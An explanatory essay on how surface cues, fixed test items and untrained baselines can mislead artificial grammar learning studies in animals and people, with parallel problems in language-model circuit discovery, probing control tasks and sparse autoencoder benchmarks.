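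Ten monkeys heard strings from the first grammar and ten heard strings from the second, for 20 minutes one evening and two minutes the next morning. Fitch and Hauser then played each monkey four new strings from each grammar and recorded whether it looked towards the loudspeaker, since monkeys tend to look more at something unexpected. Monkeys used to alternating voices looked 72 per cent of the time when they heard the other grammar and 34 per cent when they heard their own. Monkeys used to AⁿBⁿ looked about equally often for both (31 and 29 per cent). The students listened for less than three minutes and scored 93 per cent on the alternating grammar and 85 per cent on AⁿBⁿ. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins can learn a finite-state grammar but not one with nested phrases.

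However, the students could have scored well without learning AⁿBⁿ either. The only illegal strings in their test were ABAB and ABABAB. AABB contains the pair AA, which ABAB lacks, so students could tell them apart by listening for two syllables in a row in a female voice. Listening for a single change of voice would work just as well.

Fitch and Hauser accepted that success could not prove that a learner had the more powerful grammar, because a complicated enough finite-state grammar can generate any finite set of strings. They thought failure was more informative. But if a simple cue is enough to pass the test, a monkey's failure is not evidence about nesting in particular, because the monkey either did not use even that cue or did not care enough to look.

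Psychologists at the University of Burgundy repeated the students' half of the experiment but gave each A syllable its own B partner, so that if *ba* went with *gu* and *di* went with *li*, a legal string would be *ba di li gu*. After three minutes of listening, 32 students judged new strings, half of which had the partners in the wrong order. The students noticed changes in the pattern of voices, scoring about 83 per cent, but the order of the partners made no detectable difference to their answers. They also did better on six-syllable strings than on four-syllable ones, although nested pairs should be harder to follow in longer strings. Alternating voices are easier to notice when there are more alternations. Meinou de Vries and colleagues reported in 2008 that people trained on nested sequences had likewise relied on counting or noticing repetitions.

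### Choosing a better foil

A foil is an illegal string designed so that a learner relying on a particular surface cue would wrongly accept it. To determine which foils work for AⁿBⁿ, Zuidema's *Context-freeness Revisited* lists simple strategies a learner might use and works out how each would respond to each test string. The table below applies the same method to four of these strategies and to AⁿBⁿ itself.

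| The learner accepts strings that | AABB | ABAB | AAAA | BAAB | AAABB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have some As, then equally many Bs | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| have some As, then any number of Bs | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| start with AA | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| end with BB | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| contain AA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five learners give the same answers on AABB and ABAB, so a test with only those two patterns cannot distinguish them. AAAA and BAAB each expose some of the four simple strategies. AAABB exposes all four, which wrongly accept it because it starts with AA, ends with BB and contains only pairs that also occur in AABB. To reject it, a learner apparently has to compare the number of As with the number of Bs.

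A learner could still reject AAABB without comparing the number of As and Bs. Every legal string has an even number of symbols, and AAABB has five, so a learner that accepts any even-length string that changes from A to B once would reject it. That learner would accept AAAABB, which has six symbols. Rejecting AAAABB therefore rules out this strategy, provided that the learner has met runs of four As in training and so doesn't reject the string for containing something new.

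Zuidema proposed a new design for such experiments. Learners train on strings in which n is 2, 3, 5 or 6, and the test adds strings in which n is 4 or 7. The strings with n = 4 are new but no longer than those in training, so string length alone cannot explain failure on them. During training, learners also receive feedback that AAABB is wrong, which gives them a reason to attend to the numbers of As and Bs. But every foil with unequal numbers in this design has an odd length, so a learner that used the even-length strategy would still pass.

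### Starlings and mixed strategies

Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006), in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, used a stricter test than the one given to tamarins. They trained 11 starlings to respond to one pattern and not to the other, with "rattles" from starling song as the As and "warbles" as the Bs. Nine birds learned to tell AABB from ABAB, each after 9,400 to 56,200 trials.

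Gentner and colleagues further tested the first four birds to perform steadily. The birds could still tell the two patterns apart in new combinations of the same sounds and in strings of six and eight sounds. They also responded differently to ABBB, AAAB, AABBB and AAABB than to AABB. A bird that had learned only "As, then Bs" should have treated all five alike. Gentner and colleagues concluded that the birds had learned AⁿBⁿ or something equivalent, and that recognising nested patterns is therefore not uniquely human. They conceded that a finite-state grammar, "however heavily contrived", might still explain the results.

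A simpler explanation may be enough. ABBB and AAAB have the same length as the training strings, but ABBB lacks AA and AAAB lacks BB. AABBB and AAABB contain both pairs, but they have an odd length, unlike any legal string. So none of the four foils rules out both cues at once, as AAAABB would have done. Gentner and colleagues also compared the birds' responses to each foil with their responses to AAABBB, and reported a reliable difference for all except AABBB.

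Gentner and colleagues used other strings to rule out particular shortcuts. For example, a bird that listened only to the first two sounds should find AAAA and ABBA as easy to tell apart as AABB and ABAB. The birds found AAAA and ABBA harder to tell apart, and they also had more difficulty with the strings that tested for attention to the last two sounds.

Zuidema pointed out that this reasoning works only if every bird uses a single strategy all the time. Suppose some birds listen to the beginning of a string and others to the end. All of them can tell AABB from ABAB, but only the first group can tell AAAA from ABBA. The average score on AAAA and ABBA is therefore lower, even though no bird has compared the number of As with the number of Bs.

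Zuidema simulated two populations of birds to show that this could happen. In one, 70 per cent of the birds followed the AⁿBⁿ rule. The other used a mixture of simple strategies and some random responses. Both populations produced the same pattern of scores as the starlings, with accuracy falling as strings got longer and lower scores on all the control comparisons. The comparison did not include the starlings' responses to unequal numbers of As and Bs, which remain the best evidence that they had learned something more. He also noted that the starlings had heard about 300,000 training stimuli, none of which would have taught them that unequal numbers were wrong.

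Responses from individual birds might have settled whether the starlings used a mixture of strategies. Ten Cate, van Heijningen and Zuidema (2010) reported in *Reply to Gentner et al* that their requests for these data had been rejected.

*Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures* (van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues, 2009) trained eight zebra finches on AABB and ABAB. The birds did well on new examples of the same two types of sound, and the starling experiment had tested nothing beyond this. When the experimenters switched to two different types of sound, seven of the eight birds had to learn the task again. They had learned something about how the particular types of sound combined, rather than a pattern that applied to any sounds.

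The eighth bird kept responding correctly, so it had learned something more abstract. Van Heijningen and colleagues then tested this bird and three others on a set of foils and calculated which strategy made each bird's responses most likely. Rules simpler than AⁿBⁿ could explain the responses of all four, including the bird that had succeeded with new types of sound.

### Producing a nested order

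Some researchers have trained animals to produce sequences instead of judging them. In an experiment described in Science News' *Monkeys may share a key grammar-related skill with humans*, monkeys and people learned to touch four brackets in a nested order such as {[]}. Counting is not enough to get the order right, because {[}] also has two opening brackets followed by two closing ones.

A correctly nested sequence can be produced without knowledge of a nested grammar. Rey, Perruchet and Fagot, in *Centre-embedded structures are a by-product of associative learning and working memory constraints*, taught baboons to associate pairs of shapes, and the baboons then put their responses in a nested order without being trained to. An animal that sees two shapes will produce a nested order if it first picks the partner of the more recent one because it remembers that one better. *What baboons can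 (not) tell us about natural language grammars* (2016) accepts that simple mechanisms explain the baboons' behaviour, but questions whether this is evidence about the origin of nesting in human language.

### Overlap with the training strings

Another surface cue is a test string's similarity to the training strings. Beckers, Berwick and colleagues (2017), in *What do animals learn in artificial grammar studies?*, examined 11 experiments from which researchers had claimed or suggested that animals had learned rules about sequences. Each letter stood for one particular recorded sound, so strings that shared letters contained some of the same recordings.

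Beckers and colleagues measured how closely test strings resembled training strings in four ways: whether a training string contained the whole test string, how long a run of sounds the two shared, whether they began the same way, and how many sounds matched when one string was slid along the other to the best position. All 11 experiments had some bias. In one experiment on monkeys, each legal test string shared a run of four to six sounds with a training string, while the illegal ones shared at most two.

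Similarity under the sliding measure could also explain why zebra finches in one experiment seemed to learn the pattern XYX, where the first and last sounds are the same. After learning to respond to CDC but not to CCD, the birds responded more to CBC than to CCB. CBC follows the XYX pattern, but it also matches CDC in two positions, while CCB never matches CDC in more than one. CCB does match two positions of CCD, which the birds had learned not to respond to.

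Beckers and colleagues showed that the experiments could not distinguish birds that used this resemblance from birds that used rules. They said that the role of resemblance in such experiments was still untested and that animals might have used rules as well.

### The same strings for everybody

Even if an experimenter has removed every plausible surface cue, the result may still depend on which strings the experimenter happened to choose if all the participants see the same ones. Redington and Chater call this problem the "item-as-fixed-effect fallacy" and credit the argument to Clark (1973). Testing 100 people on the same 50 strings reveals a lot about how people judge those 50 strings. But the strings are also a sample, drawn from all the strings that the grammar allows or forbids, and testing more people does not make that sample larger.

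A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose that each score depends on the person's ability, the difficulty of the string and random noise, and that these have variances σ²ₚ, σ²ₛ and σ²ₙ. If P people all judge the same S strings, the variance of the average score is

σ²ₚ/P + σ²ₛ/S + σ²ₙ/(P × S)

Adding people shrinks the first and last terms but leaves the middle one unchanged. If each person instead gets a fresh set of S strings from a large supply, the middle term becomes σ²ₛ/(P × S), which also shrinks as the number of people grows.

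Suppose that the difficulty of strings has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If everyone is tested on the same 50 strings, the choice of strings will typically shift the average score up or down by about 2.8 points, however many people take part. If each of 30 people gets a fresh set of 50, the typical shift is about 0.5 points. An error of 2.8 points matters in this field because some of the disputed effects are only five or ten points above guessing.

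Individual test strings can have unintended peculiarities. Most experiments with the Reber and Allen grammar used T in place of S, which turns the legal string MSV into MTV. People may accept MTV because they know the television channel. Redington and Chater give MTM, as in Mary Tyler Moore, as another familiar legal string, but their own list includes its equivalent, MSM, as an illegal string. Familiarity would therefore raise scores on MTV and lower them on MTM.

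Reusing the standard strings helped researchers compare procedures, but repeating an experiment with the same strings and new people does not show that the result holds for the grammar's other strings. Zoltan Dienes defended the usual practice to Redington and Chater, arguing that similar effects had appeared with several grammars and so were unlikely to come from a few odd strings. Redington and Chater found this plausible for the field as a whole, but thought odd strings could still produce some of the smallest effects.

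Their remedy was to draw at random, separately for each participant, which legal strings go into training and which into the test, which illegal strings to use, and in what order to show them. Even with a grammar as small as Reber and Allen's, the standard list of 20 training strings is one of about 269 billion that could be drawn from the 41 legal strings of three to six letters.

Redington and Chater also recommended a crossover design with two grammars. One group trains on each grammar, and both take the same test, with half its strings from each grammar. Every test string is therefore legal for one group and illegal for the other. If people like a string for some irrelevant reason, as they might like MTV, that preference raises one group's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. But two whole grammars usually differ in many ways, so it can be difficult or impossible to create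 violations as small as one misplaced letter. A crossover test may therefore show that people learned something from training without showing that they learned the finer rules.

### Checking the strings by computer

Randomising the strings for each participant makes them harder to check by hand, because each new split between training and test strings changes which fragments are common. *Five Ways in Which Computational Modeling Can Help Advance Cognitive Science* (Zuidema, French and colleagues, 2019) recommends using a computer to generate the strings and check them for known confounds before the experiment begins. Researchers often discover these confounds only afterwards. In one well-known experiment on infants, the syllables differed in phonetic features as well as in the pattern under study, so the researchers had to run a second experiment.

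A computer can also find strings that satisfy many requirements at once. Zuidema and colleagues describe a study that needed eight invented three-syllable words made of syllable pairs common in Spanish, and eight more made of the same syllables in uncommon pairs. No syllable could appear twice in a set, and none of the combinations could be a real word. One of the two sets had more than three quadrillion possibilities. The researchers used backtracking, which adds one word at a time and goes back a step as soon as no remaining word fits.

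The experimenter could check a test for AⁿBⁿ in the same way, by writing a short program for each simple strategy, such as "accept anything that starts with AA", and running it on the planned strings. If any of these programs scores well, the test needs better foils. This check would have exposed the weakness in the students' test for AⁿBⁿ before anyone took it. But Zuidema and colleagues warn that a program can detect only the patterns researchers have thought to specify. A check that did not include string length would have missed the problem with AAABB.

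Beckers and colleagues released a program, aglcheck, that calculates their four measures of resemblance. Zajzon, Bouhadjar and colleagues (2026), in *SYMSeqBench*, offer a more general tool, intended for experiments on people, animals and artificial networks. They say that AGL StimSelect, an earlier program for choosing strings, is no longer in active development, and that another, AGSuite, is limited to small data sets and cannot generate grammars.

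SymSeqBench has two parts, SymSeq and SeqBench. SymSeq generates strings from finite-state grammars, Dyck languages and several other kinds of task, including some in which distant symbols depend on each other in nested or crossed order. For many of these, it can also generate strings that break the rules in different ways. It measures the complexity of single strings, sets of strings and whole grammars. SeqBench converts the symbols into input signals for an artificial network and provides tasks for testing it.

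SymSeq can also infer a finite-state grammar from a list of strings by recording which symbols follow which. This could help experimenters find foils. From AABB and AAABBB, the program would record that A can follow A, and that B can follow A or B. A grammar with only these rules would accept AAABB. Any illegal string that the inferred grammar accepts is a useful foil, because a learner that knew only which symbols can follow which would have no reason to reject it.

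### Circuits from one version of a task

Interpretability researchers risk the fixed-item error when they search for a circuit. They choose a set of prompts to represent a task, find the connections that matter most for those prompts, and call the result the circuit for the task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether such circuits also work for other versions of the same task.

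The study covered three language models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and four tasks. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Ann. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, then names the object in a particular box. The other two tasks were addition and continuing a repeated sequence.

For these four tasks, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants that kept the task the same but changed the sentence's grammar, the number of items or the subject matter. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to estimate how much each connection in the model affected its answer. They then averaged the estimates and kept the top 5 per cent of connections as the circuit.

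They tested each circuit by how much of the model's preference for the correct answer it preserved. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. Let m be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, where the wrong answer is the correct answer to a slightly altered prompt. Rai and colleagues measured m for the whole model, for the circuit alone, and for the model with the circuit disabled too. To disable a connection, they replaced its activity with its activity on the altered prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is then

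faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with everything disabled) / (m for the whole model − m with everything disabled)

If m is 6 for the whole model, −4 with everything disabled and 4 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.8. A score of 1 means that m is the same for the circuit as for the whole model, and 0 means that it is the same as with everything disabled. Scores can fall outside this range.

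Rai and colleagues then ran each circuit on 200 test prompts from a related variant and compared it with that variant's own circuit. They counted the transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit was less faithful by a larger margin than they would expect from the choice of test prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants this way, counting each model separately.

| Task | Variants | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
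|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs had circuits that worked in both directions. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own test prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. A researcher who had tested only first-object prompts could easily have presented this as the model's circuit for entity binding in general.

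The overall figure of 43 in 136 depends on the choice of items. Entity binding supplies 101 of the pairs because Rai and colleagues wrote more variants of it than of any other task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred in both directions, including all nine for repeated sequences. The results show that circuits often fail to transfer between versions of a task, but not how often this would happen for tasks in general.

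A failed transfer also doesn't prove that the model uses a different mechanism. The limit of 5 per cent may have excluded connections that matter little for one variant and more for another, even if both use the same mechanism. When only one circuit transfers, the more general circuit may include everything the other one needs. Rai and colleagues see the strongest evidence for different mechanisms in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. But nobody built these models to use known mechanisms, so we can't check this against a ground truth.

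Using a wider variety of prompts does not fully solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding in equal parts, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits found on addition alone and entity binding alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28 per cent were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the entity binding circuit. The mixed circuit was therefore mostly a combination of the two. A researcher who saw only its high scores could have wrongly concluded that the model had one mechanism for both tasks, just as averaging over several birds can hide differences in their strategies.

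Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts for which the same connections seem to matter before looking for circuits. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. In the other pairs, circuits from these groups did not consistently differ more clearly than circuits from random groups.

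## How well does a learner score without learning the grammar?

Most experimenters compare people's scores with 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, and assume that people would score this on the test without seeing any training strings. But some untrained groups have done better. Dulany and colleagues' untrained controls scored 56 per cent. Redington and Chater found 57 per cent in their own experiment, and Zoltan Dienes told them of an unpublished group that reached 60 per cent. By comparison, the students who studied whole strings in Perruchet and Pacteau's first experiment scored only 60 to 63 per cent.

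### Where untrained scores come from

Redington and Chater suggested that people might learn during the test itself. Half of the test strings are legal, and most of the illegal ones differ from them only slightly, so a person can form an idea of a typical string and reject the odd ones. In the Reber and Allen test, 42 of the 50 strings start with M or V, and the other eight are all illegal. Somebody who rejected those eight and guessed on the rest would score 58 per cent on average. Untrained people do seem to notice this, since six of the eight were among the ten illegal strings that Redington and Chater's controls found easiest to reject.

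Their other suggestion was that some strings look more legal than others even to people who have seen no examples. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* (Rolf Reber and Perruchet, 2003) favoured this explanation. It collected the scores of 16 untrained groups, which ranged from 45 to 60 per cent but averaged 50.4. If people usually learned something useful during the test, the average should be higher. This argument is not conclusive, because people's idea of a typical string could happen to fit the illegal strings better than the legal ones, which would offset any learning. But the spread suggests that accidental features of the test strings raise untrained scores in some experiments and lower them in others.

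In Reber and Perruchet's first experiment, 30 students in Dijon spent five minutes memorising 20 legal strings, and 30 others studied nothing. All 60 then judged 40 strings. Some students saw strings of consonants that are rare in French, and others saw strings of common ones. The untrained students scored 44.6 per cent with rare consonants and 51.3 per cent with common ones, while the trained students scored 55.6 and 56.2 per cent.

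The untrained students responded systematically to features of the strings. Reber and Perruchet used a regression to estimate the effects of legality and five simple features on how often students accepted each string. Together these explained about two-thirds of the variation between strings in the untrained groups, but only about a third in the trained groups. A doubled letter, as in KXXX, had the strongest effect on untrained students, making them more likely to reject a string. Reber and Perruchet thought that the instructions might explain this. The students knew that the rules were hard to find, so they may have reasoned that anything as obvious as a doubled letter could not be what the experimenter had in mind. The trained students showed no reliable reaction to doubled letters.

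This bias had no direct effect on the untrained students' scores, because ten of the 20 legal test strings and ten of the 20 illegal ones happened to contain a doubled letter. A learner can therefore score near 50 per cent despite having a strong and consistent preference.

The second experiment, with 91 students, added two control groups that did study something. One group memorised strings of random letters, and the other memorised the legal training strings with the letters of each string scrambled. In the table's last column, a negative number means that a doubled letter made people more likely to reject a string, and a number near zero means that it made little difference.

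| What people studied | Correct answers | Effect of a doubled letter |
|---|---|---|
| No strings | 48.8% | −0.82 |
| Random strings | 59.2% | −0.47 |
| Scrambled legal strings | 53.9% | 0.03 |
| Legal strings | 55.3% | 0.08 |

The people who had studied random strings scored highest, though not significantly higher than those who had studied legal ones. An experimenter whose only control group studied no strings would have reported that people learned the grammar, but one who used either of the other control groups would have reported no evidence of learning.

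Reber and Perruchet also used their regression equations to predict the scores of 11 untrained groups in earlier studies from the test strings alone. The predictions correlated 0.74 with the actual scores. In one of these studies, by Meulemans and Van der Linden, trained people had scored 53.6 per cent and untrained people 45.1 per cent, a significant difference. Reber and Perruchet attributed the untrained people's low score to unbalanced test strings.

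### Why subtracting the control score can mislead

Experimenters often measure learning by subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's. This difference equals the amount learned only if trained people keep all their initial biases and add knowledge of the grammar to them. Reber and Perruchet call this the additivity assumption, and their experiments contradict it, because training largely removed the biases.

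Subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's can then understate or overstate learning. If both groups score 60 per cent, the difference is zero, even though the untrained people may have had a bias that happened to favour correct answers while the trained people knew something about the grammar. If the trained group scores 50 per cent and the untrained group 40, the difference is ten points, even though the trained people may only have lost a bias that favoured wrong answers and started guessing.

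*Why untrained control groups provide invalid baselines* (Perruchet and Reber, 2003) illustrates this with an imaginary grammar in which a three-letter string is legal if its middle letter is T or L. In this example, untrained people reject any string with a doubled letter and accept the rest. Trained people have lost this habit but learned nothing about the middle letter, so they guess. The two tests below differ only in that the second swaps the first letters of two legal strings with each other, and does the same for two illegal strings.

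| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal strings | VTX, SLX, RTT, VLL, TTS | VTX, SLX, RTT, TLL, VTS |
| Illegal strings | VXX, SSX, RMT, VXL, TVS | VXX, SSX, RMT, TXL, VVS |
| Untrained score | 40% | 60% |
| Trained score | 50% | 50% |

After subtraction, the first test suggests that people learned something and the second suggests that they got worse. But they know the same things in both tests, and the exchanged letters are irrelevant to the grammar.

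Dienes and Altmann (2003), in *Measuring learning using an untrained control group*, agreed that training replaces biases instead of adding to them, but argued that subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's does not assume that the biases persist. They defined learning as acquiring knowledge that fits the experimenter's grammar better than whatever a person started with. By that definition, trained people should outscore untrained people whether the new knowledge adds to the old biases or replaces them.

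On this definition, even a rise from 40 to 50 per cent can count as learning. Suppose that untrained people prefer symmetrical strings and so tend to pick illegal ones, which are more symmetrical than legal ones. Someone who loses that preference after studying legal strings has learned something about them. Dienes and Altmann added that many context-free grammars produce symmetrical strings, so a feature that looks irrelevant may be part of what there is to learn. They also noted that Reber and Perruchet had themselves used an untrained group to find out what training changed.

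Perruchet and Reber replied that doubled letters are irrelevant in their example. Legal strings contain one doubled pair for every 13 strings, the same rate as three-letter strings in general. The imbalance came entirely from the choice of ten test strings. Perruchet and Reber also distrusted regression as a remedy, because the experimenter has to think of the right features beforehand. Dienes and Altmann had conceded that the usefulness of regression depends on the researcher's imagination.

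Dienes and Altmann are right that an untrained group can reveal whether training changed people's answers, and on which strings. But their prediction about scores holds only on average over many random sets of test strings, where the biases that raise and lower scores in Perruchet and Reber's example would cancel out. They may not cancel out in an experiment that gives everyone the same strings. Redington and Chater had proposed a stricter rule, that trained people must beat both 50 per cent and the controls. This rule prevents a false claim of learning when trained people score 50 per cent and controls score 40, but it still misses any learning when both groups score 60.

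### Controls that also receive training

Reber and Perruchet recommended using a control group mainly to check the test strings, and training it on material as similar as possible to the real training strings. If this group scores about 50 per cent, the test is probably balanced, although two opposite biases could also produce that score. The research question determines which features the control material should preserve. Scrambled strings keep the letters and lengths but destroy the common letter pairs, so comparison with a group trained on them can show that people learned something about order, but not that they learned more than fragments.

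In a crossover design, two groups train on different grammars and take the same test, so researchers don't have to find neutral material. Suppose half the test strings come from each grammar, and people who have learned nothing accept 70 per cent of the grammar 1 strings and 50 per cent of the grammar 2 strings. For people trained on grammar 1, the correct answers are to accept grammar 1 strings and reject grammar 2 strings, so without learning anything they score (70 + 50) / 2 = 60 per cent. For people trained on grammar 2, the correct answers are reversed, so they score (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 per cent. The two groups average 50 per cent, as they should when nobody has learned anything.

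The crossover design also works if training weakens the bias, as long as it does so equally in both groups. This is a weaker assumption than subtraction needs. But if training on grammar 2 removed the bias and training on grammar 1 left it intact, the groups would score 50 and 60 per cent, and the average of 55 would look like learning.

Perruchet and Reber called the crossover design more elegant than their own proposal, but defended theirs as easier and cheaper. Redington and Chater also wanted a third group, with no training, to show how easily people can tell the two kinds of string apart unaided. For example, if every string from one grammar were symmetrical and none from the other were, trained people would only need to remember which kind they had studied.

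### Control tasks for probes

A probe raises a similar problem. It learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned about the labels more than how the network represents the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a baseline for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always be labelled an adjective. Since these labels follow no pattern, a probe has to memorise them word by word.

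Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second's score on the control task showed that it could memorise almost any labelling of the words.

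Selectivity is a difference score, so reading it as the amount of grammatical information in the activations runs into the additivity problem. A probe that can memorise random labels has not necessarily memorised the real ones, so its 92.8 per cent accuracy on random labels cannot be treated as part of its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real ones. Subtraction also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggested that individual words may be easier to identify from the first layer, and left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

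*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task is due to the probe alone. Its method, which obtains the labels by prompting the language model, scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest among the probes compared, although a different test had suggested the opposite ranking. A probe needs to know which word is present to look up its random label, and the activations carry that information, so the network contributes to the control score too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to somebody who has the activations. Memorising arbitrary labels makes the message longer, so this measure accounts for the effort of memorising without a separate control task.

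Researchers still use selectivity, but some now match the control more closely to the real task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses probes to read variables from networks trained on formal tasks, including a Dyck language. Its control gives each string another string's full sequence of labels, which preserves any pattern that depends only on position. On the Dyck task, real probes scored 100 per cent, while control probes scored about 24 per cent, no better than guessing from position. The dispute over subtraction makes little practical difference here because the control is at guessing level, as Reber and Perruchet had recommended for people.

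*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activation patching with a given internal state will succeed. States from early in a model's written reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

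### Good reconstruction without the planted features

Researchers have usually judged sparse autoencoders by scores such as how accurately they rebuild a network's activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

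In the first version of the data, every feature was equally common. Three kinds of autoencoder captured about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had directions close to only three of the 3,200 features. This is possible because the 3,200 feature directions share a space of only 100 dimensions, so many different combinations of 20 add up to nearly the same point. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, which shows that they were recoverable in principle. TopK allows exactly 20 active latents for every activation, whereas the others allow the number to vary.

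In the second version, the most common features appeared in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about three in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in real models. All four kinds captured about 71 per cent of the variation, so reconstruction alone gave no reason to prefer TopK. But TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

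### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with baselines whose training was restricted. The first baseline kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values while the encoder learned. The second kept the encoder random while the decoder learned. The third let the decoder learn but kept each direction near its random starting point. If the usual scores measured the discovery of real features, the fully trained autoencoders should score much higher than the baselines.

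The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The second score is the accuracy of classifying texts, for example by topic or language, using a single latent. Guessing gives 0.50. The third score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as what language people speak there.

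| Autoencoder | Variation captured | Classifying from one latent | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe what activated each latent and another use the description to predict which passages would activate it. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the one whose decoder was kept near random directions scored 0.88. They concluded that current scores cannot establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, but presented this as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

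The baselines came close, but no single baseline matched full training on every measure. The random decoder did best at classification and badly at editing, while the decoder kept near random directions did the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variation captured, 21 of 30 for classification, and 20 of 30 for editing.

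The "near random" baseline can also learn more than its name suggests. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A direction that obeys this rule can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline could therefore turn its latents well towards real features, so its good results are weaker evidence against the scores than the results of the baselines with a completely fixed part.

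### Broken autoencoders and a perfect one

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the scores from SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. He trained 35 autoencoders, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, on artificial activations with 16,384 planted features. He added three deliberately degraded controls, two with random weights and one trained autoencoder with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. He also built an oracle, a perfect autoencoder whose decoder contained 4,096 of the planted directions and whose encoder gave their exact strengths. A useful score should rank the oracle first, the degraded controls last and the rest by how well they recovered the features.

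Sparse probing, which classifies from a few latents, ranked the trained autoencoders in mostly the same order as did the match between their directions and the planted ones, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9. But its accuracy easily reached its ceiling. With 16 latents, it detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy in nearly every trained autoencoder, although their average match to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

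The spurious correlation removal test did worse. The researcher trains a probe on biased examples, such as texts in which all the doctors are men, then switches off the latents associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the usual setting of ten latents, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 latents switched off, better autoencoders tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.64).

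Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms recognition of that category more than recognition of others. At the method's usual setting, its score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with recovery of the planted features.

Chanin then applied two of the degradations to an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and ran six tests.

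| Test | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing with more data sets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing one fact | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

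The first three tests could not detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the encoder. Random weights scored lower on all six, but without a baseline, a researcher might mistake a score of 0.744 for that of a weak but meaningful autoencoder. Chanin counted targeted probe perturbation among the tests that detected both degradations, but its margin was small, since the intact autoencoder's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs.

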